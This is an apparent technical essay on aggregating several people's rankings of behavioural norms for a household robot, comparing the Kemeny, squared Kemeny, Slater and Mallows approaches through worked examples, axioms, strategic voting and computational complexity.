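So far the rule has little support beyond the fact that contradicting few individual judgments sounds reasonable. *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) gives a better argument for it. The paper proves that, of all rules that take a profile and return one ranking, or several in case of a tie, only Kemeny's meets three conditions.

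The rule is **neutral**, meaning that it treats all norms alike and depends only on where people rank them. If every demonstrator swapped F and P in her ranking, F and P would swap places in the result.

**Reinforcement**, which Young and Levenglick call consistency, requires, for example, that if one robot learns the ranking FPNC from the people upstairs and another learns FPNC from the people downstairs, a robot that learns from everyone together also learns FPNC. If the separate results contain ties, the joint result should consist of exactly the rankings that both groups produced.

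Under the **Condorcet condition**, a result may not list norm B immediately above norm A if a majority puts A above B. If A and B are tied and are neighbours in an acceptable result, swapping them must give another acceptable result. The condition applies only to neighbours because, when majority preferences form a cycle, no ranking can agree with the majority on every pair.

The last condition excludes some well-known methods. In the example, the Borda scores from the previous section give the ranking NPFC. Most people put P above N, F above P and C above F, so a majority rejects the order of all three neighbouring pairs. The condition alone still leaves five of the 24 rankings: FPNC, PNCF, NCFP, NFPC and CFPN.

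Kemeny's rule meets all three conditions. The distance does not depend on what the norms are about, so the rule is neutral. A ranking that minimises the total distance for each of two groups also minimises it for the two combined, so the rule satisfies reinforcement. If a ranking places B immediately above A against a majority, swapping them reduces the total distance by the margin on that pair and changes no other pair, so the original ranking was not optimal.

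The hard part is to show that no other rule meets these conditions. Young and Levenglick first prove that under them the result can depend only on the margins. If two groups have the same margins, one can add a third group whose margins cancel those of either, and reinforcement then forces the two groups to have the same result. Next they treat each set of margins as a point in space and look at the region where each ranking wins, which reinforcement makes convex. The boundary between the regions of two neighbouring rankings lies exactly where both rankings overrule the same total margin, as it does under Kemeny's rule.

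Reinforcement is the most appealing of these conditions, but it applies to whole rankings and not to the top place alone. Suppose five more people join the seven, three with the ranking FNCP and two with NFCP. The Kemeny ranking of these five is FNCP, so both groups put F first. But in the combined group of twelve, F and N tie at six to six, and the optimal rankings are FNCP and NFCP. N therefore shares first place, although neither group alone put it first.

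Young and Levenglick also prove that a rule which only picks winners cannot satisfy reinforcement if it follows Condorcet's principle, which requires it to pick a norm that beats all the others when there is one. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) describes this result as one of the two main arguments against the principle. The other is that a voter can sometimes get a better winner by not voting. The axioms therefore give no particular reason to use Kemeny's rule if a robot only needs to know which norm comes first.

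### When the largest group gets everything

A more serious objection to the Condorcet condition is that it can let one group determine the whole ranking. In the example, the Kemeny ranking is that of the largest group, three people out of seven. When more than half of the demonstrators share a ranking, Kemeny's rule always returns it, regardless of the others' rankings.

In *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) argue that in many applications it is unacceptable for a ranking with more than half the weight to decide the whole outcome. Their main example is a traveller choosing hotels who gives price 60% of the weight, reviews 30% and location 10%. Kemeny's rule gives her the ranking by price alone. They revive another rule from Kemeny's 1959 article, which squares each ranking's distance from the outcome before adding. Squaring makes one large distance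 count for more than several small ones with the same total. In a test with six real hotels, the price and review rankings disagreed on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the squared rule agreed with the price ranking on seven pairs and with the review ranking on three.

The squared rule returns NFPC for the seven demonstrators. Its sum of squares is 2 × 3² + 2 × 2² + 3 × 2² = 38, against 50 for FPNC. NFPC doesn't exactly match any demonstrator's ranking, but it contradicts each of them on at most three of the six pairs, while FPNC contradicts two of them on four.

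Young and Levenglick dismissed the squared rule because it violates the Condorcet condition. Lederer and colleagues argue that this dismissal was too quick. They prove that the squared rule is the only one that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, a mild continuity requirement and proportionality. Proportionality requires that when a profile contains just two rankings, the output agrees with each on a share of the disputed pairs that matches its weight. Both rules satisfy neutrality and reinforcement, so the choice between them depends on whether one wants majority rule or proportional influence.

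To compute the squared rule, the designer needs each person's complete ranking and not just the margins, which is a practical disadvantage because behaviour often reveals only part of a ranking. But I doubt that this should decide which rule to use. If the seven simply want different things from their robot, it is hard to see why three of them should get their whole ranking. If they are all trying to answer the same question and some are mistaken, there is no reason to give the mistakes proportional influence. Lederer and colleagues themselves accept the majority principle when the aim is to discover a true ranking.

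### The argument from a true order

The second argument for Kemeny's rule starts from that aim. Condorcet thought of voters as people who try to find the right answer and sometimes fail. He knew that the resulting majorities could form a cycle, but his method for breaking cycles works only for three options. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, worked out what the idea implies in general. It needs four premises:

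- The norms have a true order.
- On each pair, a person judges correctly with a probability p above one half.
- This p is the same for every person and every pair.
- The judgments are independent of one another.

Suppose FPNC is the true order. Of the seven people's 42 judgments, 28 agree with it and 14 contradict it, so the probability of these judgments is p²⁸(1 − p)¹⁴. If PNCF is the true order, the probability is p²⁷(1 − p)¹⁵. The first is larger by a factor of p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 if p is 0.6 and 9 if p is 0.9. Each further contradiction divides the probability by the same factor, so the ranking with the fewest contradictions makes the data most likely, whatever p is.

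Even the most likely order, FPNC, has only about a 24% probability of being the true order if p is 0.6 and all 24 orders were equally probable beforehand. The norm most likely to be first can also differ from the norm that this order puts first. Young points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option, and the example illustrates this. With p at 0.52, the norm most likely to be first is N, which has the highest Borda score. At 0.6 it is P, by a very small margin, and at 0.7 it is F.

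### Is there a true order of norms?

Many people will reject the first premise because they think there is nothing to estimate. A resident who sleeps badly and a resident who works from home want different things from a cleaning robot without either being mistaken.

Sometimes, though, there is an underlying ranking to estimate. The demonstrators may be employees trying to follow a company's policy, or drivers who half remember the traffic code. A designer might also want to know what the residents would agree on after thinking it over, and treat their present rankings as imperfect reports of that.

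Young gives a more general reply in *Optimal Group Decisions*. He argues that, under suitable conditions, the search for a correct order and the search for a fair compromise between different values lead to the same method. A designer could then use Kemeny's rule without deciding whether moral truths exist. But the reply works only for those who accept the conditions. Someone who thinks a fair compromise should be proportional will choose the squared rule instead, which changes the top norm in the example from F to N.

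The data can also count against a single true order. If FPNC were true and p were two thirds, a person with a consistent ranking would report PNCF about 2.5% of the time and NCFP about 1.3%. Two of the seven people reported PNCF, and two reported NCFP. Independent mistakes would scatter people over many rankings near the true one, but these people fall into three blocs. That looks much more like three sets of priorities than one set with many mistakes.

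### Are the errors independent and equally likely?

Judgments about different pairs are not independent within each person. Someone with a consistent ranking who puts F above P and P above N must also put F above N. This doesn't affect the result, because the Mallows distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole rankings, leads to the same Kemeny ranking.

Dependence between people does more damage. Suppose the three people who rank FPNC all learned their priorities from the same parent. Their rankings are then closer to one judgment than to three. If we count them as one person, the margin of F over P falls from three to one, the margins of N over F and C over F rise from one to three, and the Kemeny ranking becomes PNCF. A designer can reduce the problem by choosing demonstrators from different backgrounds or giving less weight to people who share a source, but has to know about the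 source first.

The assumption that every pair is equally hard to judge is no safer. People probably find it easier to compare preventing an injury with keeping a schedule than to compare two kinds of noise. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* replaces the single p with probabilities that differ between pairs. If we know these probabilities and treat the judgments as independent, we can correct for the differences by multiplying each margin by log(p/(1 − p)) for its pair before adding them up.

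Suppose that people are right 80% of the time when they compare F with N or with C, and 60% of the time on every other pair. The penalty for overruling F over P is then 3 × log(1.5) ≈ 1.22, and the penalty for overruling both N over F and C over F is 2 × log(4) ≈ 2.77, so PNCF wins. The designer cannot infer these probabilities from seven rankings, so using unequal ones requires outside evidence about which comparisons people get wrong. Equal probabilities are also a guess, but the designer cannot adjust them to get a preferred answer.

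Both arguments also assume that people report their real priorities. One of the two people who rank NCFP could do better by lying. If she claims to rank NCPF, the margin of F over P drops to one and the result becomes PNCF, which agrees with her true ranking on three pairs instead of two. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that, with five or more options and an even number of voters, no rule that treats voters equally and respects unanimity can guarantee that nobody gains by lying. Kemeny's rule with suitable tie-breaking does guarantee this when there are only three options. Learning from behaviour offers some protection, since a resident who wants to mislead the robot has to live by the false priorities while it watches.

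### Narrow majorities on grave norms

Kemeny's rule gives a judgment about injuries the same weight as a judgment about tidiness. If N were a norm against waking a seriously ill resident, FPNC would still put punctuality above it, against the judgment of four people, because four to three is a narrow majority. Many people would say that a narrow majority on a serious matter deserves more weight than a wide one on a trivial matter.

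A defender can answer that this is what neutrality means. Demonstrators who think a norm is grave can rank it high, and a designer who adds extra weight replaces their view of what is grave with her own. This answer has some merit, but a ranking doesn't show how much more important one norm is than another. Someone who thinks N is slightly more important than F submits the same judgment as someone who thinks it is vastly more important.

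The designer can give up neutrality and multiply each margin by a stake. In the example, if the majority for N over F counts double, FPNC and PNCF tie, each contradicting weighted margins that total three. If it counts more than double, PNCF wins. The method is otherwise unchanged, but the ranking now depends on a number that somebody has to justify. Weights learned from each demonstrator's behaviour are not enough to justify it, because behaviour fixes those weights only within a range, and one person's weights need not be on the same scale as another's.

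If a norm is so grave that no majority should be able to rank punctuality above it, it is better to keep it out of the vote. The designer can do this with the strict priority levels described earlier, putting the norm on a higher level and using Kemeny's rule for the rest.

Under the true-order argument, estimating the most likely order and deciding how to act are separate tasks, and the objection treats them as one. The stakes do not change which order is most likely, but they do change what a machine should do when its estimate may be wrong. If waking the patient is far worse than cleaning late, a robot can reasonably protect N even while FPNC remains the most likely order. But then it is no longer acting on the Kemeny ranking, and the maximum-likelihood argument does not justify what it does.

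### Ties

The rule sometimes decides very little, as with the three people in the flat, whose rankings are PNF, NFP and FPN. Every margin in their cycle is one. Each of their rankings contradicts one majority and has a total distance of four, while the other three possible rankings contradict two majorities and have a total distance of five. PNF, NFP and FPN are therefore all Kemeny rankings, and each norm comes first in one of them, second in another and last in the third.

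Any rule that treats people equally and norms equally has this problem, not just Kemeny's. If we replace P by N, N by F and F by P throughout, we get the same three rankings, held by different people. The rule's result must therefore treat the three norms equally, which no single ranking can do.

Other ties leave fewer pairs undecided. In the group of twelve above, both optimal rankings put F and N above C, and C above P, so only the order of F and N is undecided. Madarasi studies whether some Kemeny ranking puts one item above another and whether every Kemeny ranking does, which together show whether a pair is settled. These questions can be very hard to answer when there are many norms, but with four a computer can list all 24 rankings and check.

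To order the open pairs, the designer has to use something outside the demonstrators' rankings. Lederer breaks ties with a ranking fixed in advance, which favours some norms over others. Giving the owner of the flat a casting vote would favour a person instead. The designer could also pick one of the optimal rankings at random, or let the robot keep only the priorities that all the optimal rankings share and ask the residents about the rest. In the flat, the optimal rankings share no priorities, so the robot would have to ask about every pair.

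## Slater rankings and minimum feedback arc sets: contradicting the fewest majorities

Kemeny's rule puts F (finishing on time) first in the running example, because the noise norms, N and C, beat it by only four to three. A Slater ranking contradicts the fewest pairwise majorities, whatever their margins, so a four-to-three majority counts as much as a unanimous one. This moves F from first place to last:

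| Ranking | Majorities contradicted | Number | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNCF (Slater) | F over P | 1 | 3 |
| FPNC (Kemeny) | N over F, C over F | 2 | 2 |
| NCFP | P over N, P over C | 2 | 6 |

PNCF is the only ranking that contradicts just one majority, because F over P is the only arrow that the two three-norm cycles share. Under this ranking, a robot that finds the hall occupied all day leaves it until tomorrow, whereas under the Kemeny ranking it comes back at night.

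The rule comes from experimental psychology. *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons* (Slater, 1961) took up a method psychologists had used since the 1890s, in which a judge is shown pairs of objects and picks one from each. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) describes Slater's procedure as finding a linear order that reverses as few of the judge's choices as possible. Slater had one judge and one choice per pair, so there were no margins to consider. Voting theorists later replaced the judge's choice with the majority's.

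### The same problem as a graph

A feedback arc set of the majority tournament is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. A minimum feedback arc set has the fewest arrows or, if the arrows have weights, the least total weight.

If we list the norms from top to bottom in ranked order, the arrows that point up are the majorities that the ranking contradicts. Removing them leaves no cycle, because all the remaining arrows point down. Conversely, if removing some set of arrows leaves no cycle, we can rank the norms so that every remaining arrow points down, and any arrow that points up must be in the removed set. The smallest number of majorities that a ranking can contradict is therefore the size of a minimum feedback arc set.

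Slater's problem is thus the unweighted feedback arc set problem on a tournament, and Kemeny's is the same problem with the margins as weights. When all margins are equal, the two rules give the same result. For q demonstrators and a common margin Δ, Madarasi gives the exact relation:

total distance = (q − Δ)/2 × number of pairs + Δ × number of contradicted majorities

The first term is the same for every ranking, so the result depends only on how many majorities the ranking contradicts. This always holds for three demonstrators who never all agree on a pair, because every majority among them is two to one. For the three people in the flat, the formula gives 3 + 1 = 4, as before.

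### Should a narrow majority count as much as a wide one?

Slater's rule discards information by counting every majority equally, whatever its size. Maas and colleagues make this complaint about any method that reduces repeated choices to bare majorities before looking for an order. We can measure the loss under Condorcet's assumptions. If each person judges a pair correctly with probability 0.6, a five-to-two majority is (0.6/0.4)³ ≈ 3.4 times as likely to arise when it is right as when it is wrong. The factor is 1.5 for one four-to-three majority and 2.25 for two together. One five-to-two majority is therefore stronger evidence than two four-to-three majorities, but Slater's rule gives it half their combined weight.

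The effect can be more extreme. Suppose three demonstrators rank FPNC, three rank NCFP and one ranks PNCF. Six of the seven put F above P, and the majorities for P over N, P over C, N over F and C over F are all four to three. The arrows are the same as before, so the Slater ranking is still PNCF, which only one demonstrator holds and which reverses a priority the other six share. Three rankings tie under Kemeny's rule, but all of them keep F above P.

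A Slater ranking never reverses a unanimous priority, at least if every demonstrator has ranked every norm. Suppose everybody puts N above C, but a ranking puts C above N. Swapping the two removes the contradiction with the majority for N over C. The swap adds no contradictions overall with majorities involving the norms in between, because N beats every norm that C beats, and every norm that beats N also beats C. The original ranking therefore contradicted more majorities than necessary, so it was not a Slater ranking.

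Slater's rule is also sensitive to single votes. If one of the two people who rank PNCF in the running example switched to PFNC, the majorities would agree on FPNC, as we saw earlier, and F would move from last place to first in the Slater ranking. The Kemeny ranking is FPNC either way.

Counting every pair equally is still the right choice in some situations, most clearly in Slater's own, where there is one judgment per pair. If a company's ethics committee has ruled once on each pair of norms and recorded only the outcome, there are no margins to use. The same is true of a single demonstrator whose pairwise choices form a cycle, since her choices give a tournament rather than a ranking. Nurmi (2014), in *Are we done with preference rankings?*, proposes building social choice theory on such individual tournaments, focusing on Slater's rule, because intransitive or incomplete preferences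 can rest on reasonable considerations.

Another argument for counting all majorities equally is that a narrow majority can have as much authority as a large one. A court's four-to-three ruling, for example, binds as firmly as a unanimous one. If the residents have agreed to settle each pair by majority vote, a designer could reasonably look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of these decisions. But the argument requires such an agreement. Seven people whom a robot happened to observe have not made any decisions together, and a four-to-three split among them may only reflect who was at home.

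A weaker argument is that the margins may reflect how often a conflict arose and not how strongly people feel about it. This is a real problem with behavioural data, but discarding the margins is a drastic remedy. Singh (1976), in *A Note on Paired Comparison Rankings*, offers a milder one for pairs that judges have compared unequally often. Each contradicted majority adds

(wins − losses)² / number of comparisons

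to a ranking's penalty. Kemeny's rule treats a record of five to two and a record of twelve to nine alike, since both have a margin of three. Singh's formula gives the first a penalty of 9/7 and the second 9/21, so the clearer result counts three times as much. For the seven demonstrators, FPNC has a penalty of 2/7 and PNCF has 9/7, which again favours the Kemeny ranking. A designer who has the margins should normally use them.

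### Norms that never came into conflict

A machine that learns from behaviour will often have no arrow between two norms because no demonstrator ever had to choose between them. An arrow is also missing when people split evenly. The graph looks the same in both cases, although only an even split is evidence of how people rank the two norms.

In a complete tournament, removing the arrows of a minimum feedback arc set gives the same ranking as reversing them. In the running example, the arrow from F to P is removed. Putting it back must complete a cycle, since otherwise there would have been no need to remove it. The remaining arrows therefore contain a path from P to F, which puts P above F. The same holds for every removed arrow, so the remaining arrows determine a complete ranking.

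When some pairs have no arrow between them, the majorities that remain may determine only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose the demonstrators never had to choose between making noise at night and making noise during a call, so there is no arrow between N and C. Removing F over P leaves P above N and C, and both of them above F, but N and C are unranked relative to each other. Under Kemeny's rule, we instead remove N over F and C over F. This leaves F above P and P above N and C, and N and C are still unranked relative to each other.

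A gap can also affect norms elsewhere in the ranking. If the missing pair is N and F, two cycles remain, one through P, C and F and one through all four norms. Both contain C over F and F over P, so removing either arrow breaks both cycles. FPNC and PNCF therefore tie under Slater's rule, and F can be first or last. Kemeny's rule still gives FPNC, because the majority for C over F is narrower than the majority for F over P. A designer would benefit from asking the residents about N and F, since their answer could settle the place of F.

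Software for complete tournaments can handle missing comparisons if each incomparable pair is represented by two opposite arrows, each with weight one half, as Karpinski and Schudy do in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness*. Every ranking contradicts one of the two arrows, so the pair adds one half to every ranking's total and doesn't affect which ranking is best. The software still outputs a complete ranking, and the designer must remember that it ordered some pairs without any evidence.

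Maas and colleagues' own method works on incomplete graphs directly. They designed it for one judge who answers each question several times, and they also apply it to social choice. With demonstrators in place of repetitions, it works as follows:

1. Accept every unanimous priority, together with whatever follows from these by transitivity.
2. Add the widest remaining majority, and again everything that follows.
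3. Continue down to the narrowest majorities, and overrule any that contradict what is already in place.

In the running example, the method accepts N over C first. It then accepts the five-to-two majorities for F over P, P over N and P over C, which together place F above both N and C. It rejects the four-to-three majorities for N over F and C over F because they contradict that order, so the final ranking is FPNC. The ranked pairs voting rule follows much the same principle.

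If the unanimous priorities form a cycle, the method stops, and Maas and colleagues recommend that the user reconsider the data. This sensible precaution would have caught the earlier household whose weekday and weekend priorities combined into a unanimous cycle. The Slater and Kemeny rules would both have treated that record as an ordinary three-way tie.

### Splitting a norm

Somebody has to decide whether "no noise" is one norm or several. N and C came from such a decision, since the flat had only one noise norm and the running example has two. Suppose we begin with N alone and add further noise norms that every demonstrator ranks directly below it. The demonstrators' views stay the same throughout:

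| Noise norms | Place of F under Slater's rule | Place of F under Kemeny's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | three-way tie: first, second or last | first (overrules 1, against 3 for last place) |
| 2 | last | first (2 against 3) |
| 3 | last | tie: first or last (3 against 3) |
| 4 or more | last | last (4 or more against 3) |

Putting F first contradicts one narrow majority for each noise norm, while putting it last contradicts only the majority for F over P. Slater's rule therefore puts F last as soon as there are two noise norms. Because the majority for F over P has a margin of three, Kemeny's rule puts F last only when there are more than three noise norms.

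Under Slater's rule, splitting a norm can help the norm that beats it. Splitting only N puts P first, splitting only F puts N first, and splitting only P puts F first. A manufacturer that wanted its robot to prioritise finishing on time could therefore split the privacy norm into one for bedrooms and one for bathrooms, and people reading the longer list would be unlikely to suspect that it favoured punctuality.

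Whether this is a flaw depends on what the norms are. If four noise norms protect different people at different times, a ranking that puts punctuality above all of them contradicts four separate majorities, and it seems right to count each one. If the four norms describe the same duty, the rule counts one disagreement four times. Neither rule distinguishes these cases, so the designer has to merge duplicate norms before counting.

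Conitzer (2005), in *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates*, offers a partial check. He calls a set of options similar if every option outside the set either beats all its members or loses to all of them. He proves that some Slater ranking keeps a similar set together, so we can treat the set as one option whose arrows count as many times as it has members. N and C are similar. If we merge them, the arrows from P to the pair and from the pair to F count twice, while F over P counts once. Contradicting F over P therefore contradicts the fewest majorities, which gives the ranking P, then the pair, then F.

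A program could list such sets for the designer to inspect, but it should not merge them automatically. When the majorities contain no cycle, any neighbouring norms in the ranking form a similar set, even if one concerns injury and the other dust. The test compares only wins and losses, so the designer has to read the norms to decide whether they express the same duty.

Another option is a method that splitting affects less. Under Maas and colleagues' procedure, F stays first however many noise norms there are, because the four-to-three majorities always come last. Under Singh's formula, F drops to last place only when there are more than nine noise norms.

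### Why both rankings are hard to compute

With four norms we can check all 24 rankings, but with 14 there are about 87 billion, and with 20 about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard under both rules, so almost certainly no method always avoids a search that grows explosively with the number of norms. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

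Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that the feedback arc set problem is NP-hard on directed graphs where some pairs have no arrow between them. Tournaments were harder to settle, because a proof has to specify an arrow for every pair without the extra arrows breaking the construction. Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen raised the question in 1992. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman gave a proof of NP-hardness in 2005 that relied on randomness, and Noga Alon then removed the randomness. Pierre Charbit, Stéphan Thomassé and Anders Yeo also published a proof, as did Conitzer.

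Conitzer's proof uses the splitting effect. He starts from the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that as many logical clauses as possible, such as "x or not y", are true. Each variable becomes six groups of similar options, so large that contradicting the arrows between two groups adds more contradictions than the clauses could avoid. Three of the groups form a cycle, which a ranking can break in three equally good ways, and two of these ways stand for "true" and "false". Each clause becomes a single option, which fits into the ranking with fewer contradictions if the chosen values make the clause true. Anyone who could find a Slater ranking quickly could therefore also find the best choice of values quickly.

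These proofs allow the number of voters to grow with the number of options, but a robot may have only a handful of demonstrators. With two, Kemeny's problem is easy because either person's ranking is optimal. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard for four voters and every larger even number, and noted that the case of three was open. Bachmeier and colleagues later showed that seven voters are enough to produce a slight variant of Conitzer's tournaments. Adding two people with opposite rankings changes no margin, so hardness for seven implies hardness for every larger odd number, leaving only three and five open.

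In July 2026, Peters and Madarasi independently proved that the problem is NP-hard for three rankings, answering a 25-year-old question. Peters had been asking language models for some time to prove the case of five rankings. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof in about six hours and 45 minutes, and later found one for three rankings in roughly four hours. Peters simplified the construction, partly with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

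Both proofs start from the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Every majority in both constructions is two to one, so all margins are equal. The proofs therefore show that finding a Slater ranking is also hard when there are three voters.

Madarasi also shows that the Kemeny ranking is easy to read off when every majority meets the earlier two-thirds condition. If the guaranteed support is any lower, finding the ranking is NP-hard for every fixed number of rankings of three or more. There is also no known short way to confirm that a proposed ranking is optimal.

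### Finding the best ranking in practice

NP-hardness describes how the work grows as lists get longer, so it does not show that a list of 20 norms is difficult to rank. The instances in the proofs are enormous. In Peters's construction, a network needs at least seven points before it can have a link, and with seven points there are more than 172 million options to rank. He chose large constants to keep the argument simple, but even a far smaller version would have little relevance to a household robot.

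For lists of realistic length, **dynamic programming** finds an exact answer. The method relies on the fact that the cost of placing a norm below a set of others does not depend on the order within that set. It therefore needs the best cost only once for each set of norms, and it builds larger sets from smaller ones:

best(S) = the smallest value, over each norm x in S, of best(S without x) + the margins by which x beats the other norms in S

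Here x is the norm that comes last in S, so the order contradicts every majority x wins within S. In the running example, the best order of F, P and N is FPN, which contradicts only the majority for N over F, so the total contradicted margin is 1. Placing C below these three adds 1 for C over F, which makes 2. Placing F last gives a total of 3, all from F over P, because the other three norms have no cycle. Placing P last gives 6, and placing N last gives at least 8. The smallest total is 2, for FPNC. If we replace every margin by one, the same calculation gives the Slater ranking, and a pair that nobody compared adds nothing.

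A list of 14 norms has 16,384 subsets to consider, and a list of 20 has 1,048,576. For 20 norms, the computer compares about ten million possibilities, which takes an ordinary laptop seconds. Each additional norm roughly doubles the work, so the method becomes impractical somewhere above 30 norms.

Longer lists call for **integer programming**. The program has a variable for each pair of norms, equal to one if the first is above the second and zero otherwise. Constraints on every set of three norms forbid cycles, and a commercial or open-source solver finds the ranking that contradicts the smallest total margin. *A branch-and-bound algorithm to solve the linear ordering problem for weighted tournaments* (2006) describes a specialised alternative that also searches for an exact optimum, discarding large groups of rankings that cannot contain it.

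Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, speed up such searches by fixing the order of many pairs in advance. Their test proves that F is above P in every Kemeny ranking of the running example. If a ranking has P above F, moving F to just above P satisfies the majority for F over P, which has a margin of three. The move can violate only the majorities for N over F and C over F, whose margins add up to two. The new ranking is therefore better whichever norms lay between P and F, so no ranking with P above F is optimal.

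An earlier test gave equal weight to this move and the opposite one, in which P drops to just below F. The second move could contradict the majorities for P over N and P over C, each by a margin of three. The average possible loss is four, more than the gain of three, so the earlier test cannot settle the pair. Phung and Hamel choose the weights to suit each pair. Their test also settles P over N and N over C, which determines the whole ranking without any search. Combined with integer programming and splitting the list into blocks, their approach can handle up to about a thousand options.

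Conitzer's similar sets also reduce the work. To find one, we start with two norms and add any norm that beats one member of the set and loses to another, until nothing more qualifies. If we start with N and C, nothing qualifies, so they already form a similar set. If we start with P and N, we add F and then C, which gives the whole list and doesn't help. Once we have a similar set, the program can solve it and the shortened list separately. In Conitzer's tests on simulated voters, this preprocessing took almost no time and often made the search much faster. Under Kemeny's rule, the members of a set must also receive exactly the same number of votes against each outside norm. N and C meet this condition, but Conitzer expects it to hold much less often than the Slater version.

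Karpinski and Schudy give an exact algorithm whose running time depends mainly on how many majorities the best ranking contradicts, so it is fast when the majorities are nearly consistent. It first shrinks the problem with two rules. A norm that belongs to no three-norm cycle can be set aside, because everything that beats it can go above it and everything it beats can go below. If an arrow belongs to more three-norm cycles than the number of contradictions allowed, the ranking must contradict that arrow. F over P belongs to two such cycles, so no ranking with only one contradiction can keep it.

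Approximate methods are faster still. **Pivoting**, which Ailon, Charikar and Newman analysed, picks a norm at random, puts the norms that beat it above and the norms that lose to it below, then repeats this within each group. On average, the result contradicts at most three times the minimum number of majorities. In the running example, starting with N or C gives PNCF, which contradicts one majority. Starting with P gives FPNC and starting with F gives NCFP, each of which contradicts two, so the average is 1.5. Claire Mathieu and Warren Schudy's approximation scheme can get as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time, but its running time increases sharply with the accuracy required.

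With 14 to 20 norms, there is no good reason to accept an approximation. As Conitzer points out, an approximate ranking effectively changes the voting rule. Here, a randomly chosen pivot would determine whether the robot puts punctuality first, third or last, and the designer would have to explain this to the residents. Computational hardness becomes relevant when a machine has to rank thousands of items, such as possible responses from a language model.

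Collecting enough data is a more serious obstacle than computing the ranking. Twenty norms form 190 pairs, and each demonstrator would have to reveal a priority on nearly all of them. Faster computation also can't remove ties. If 18 norms fall into six separate cycles like the one in the flat, with equal margins in each, there are 3⁶ = 729 optimal rankings under either rule. The program can list them all, but the designer needs another basis for choosing among them.

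## Probabilistic orders: distributions over rankings and lotteries

Under Kemeny's rule, FPNC (finishing on time, then staying out of occupied rooms, then the two noise norms) beats PNCF by only one contradiction, but the ranking alone doesn't show how close the result was. A machine can instead use a probabilistic order, which is a probability distribution over rankings or over top choices. Designers use the probabilities to express how unsure the machine should be about the correct order of the norms, if there is one, or to have it choose at random between the demonstrators' wishes, if they simply want different things.

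### How sure can the machine be of the order?

The **Mallows model**, which dates from 1957, assumes that people's rankings scatter around one central ranking c. A person reports the ranking r with probability

φ^d(r, c) / Z

Here d is the Kendall tau distance and φ is a dispersion factor between zero and one. If φ is close to zero, almost everyone reports the central ranking, and if φ is one, all rankings are equally likely. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) notes that Z has a closed form under this distance, which for four norms is

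Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)(1 + φ + φ² + φ³)

With φ = 1/2, Z is about 4.92. A person then reports the central ranking about 20% of the time, and each ranking one swap of neighbours away from it about 10% of the time. This is as accurate as judging each pair correctly two times out of three.

To find the central ranking from the data, suppose that all 24 rankings were equally probable beforehand. Z is the same for every central ranking, so it cancels, and the posterior probability of a ranking is proportional to φ raised to its total distance from the seven demonstrators. That distance is 12 plus the margins the ranking overrules, and the 12 cancels too. With φ = 1/2, each further overruled vote of margin therefore halves the probability:

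| Central ranking | Margins overruled | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| FPNC | 2 | 40.3% |
| PNCF | 3 | 20.2% |
| PNFC, NFPC | 4 | 10.1% each |
| PFNC, FNPC | 5 | 5.0% each |
| NPCF, NCFP | 6 | 2.5% each |
| the other 16 | 7 to 16 | 4.2% together |

The most probable order is the Kemeny ranking, as the maximum-likelihood argument implies. The full distribution also shows how secure each of the ranking's priorities is. The rankings that put F above P have a total probability of 60%. N is above C with 99% probability, but F is above N with only 52%. A robot that can ask the residents one question should therefore ask about F and N rather than N and C.

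These figures depend heavily on φ. FPNC has a probability of 77% if φ is 0.2 and 14% if φ is 0.8. With FPNC at the centre, the value that best fits the seven rankings is about 0.62, which gives FPNC a probability of 28%. A designer who doesn't want to fix φ can give it a probability distribution, as *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders* does.

With many norms, the designer can't list all the rankings and has to sample them. *Pseudo-Mallows for Efficient Probabilistic Preference Learning* (2022) reports that this is difficult because the posterior has several peaks, so a sampler that moves in small steps gets stuck on one of them. Even the small example has five peaks if each step swaps two neighbouring norms. Every such swap from PNCF leads to a less probable ranking, although FPNC is twice as probable as PNCF.

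The model also assumes that a central ranking exists, as *Informative extended Mallows priors in the Bayesian Mallows model* (2019) states, and a designer cannot tell from the posterior if this is wrong. Suppose that 70 people were split in the same proportions as the seven. All margins would be ten times as large, and FPNC would have a probability of 99.9%, even though four people in seven would still put N above F. More data removes uncertainty about the central ranking without removing any disagreement, so the 60% for F over P does not measure how divided the household is.

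### Acting on an uncertain order

A robot with a posterior could simply follow the most probable ranking, but it would then ignore the 60% chance that this ranking is wrong. The alternative is to minimise the expected violation cost over all 24 rankings. This requires a weight for each place in the ranking, which the demonstrators' rankings do not supply. Suppose the designer decides that breaking the top norm for one time step costs 8, the second 4, the third 2 and the last 1:

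| Norm | First | Second | Third | Last | Expected cost of one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 36% | 44% | 16% | 4% | 4.98 |
| F | 46% | 17% | 14% | 23% | 4.88 |
| N | 18% | 36% | 46% | 1% | 3.79 |
| C | 0% | 3% | 25% | 72% | 1.35 |

Because the total violation cost is a weighted sum, its expected value depends only on these averages. The designer can compute them once and use them as ordinary weights in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. When the hall is occupied all day, the robot comes back at night, since breaking N adds less to the total than breaking P or F.

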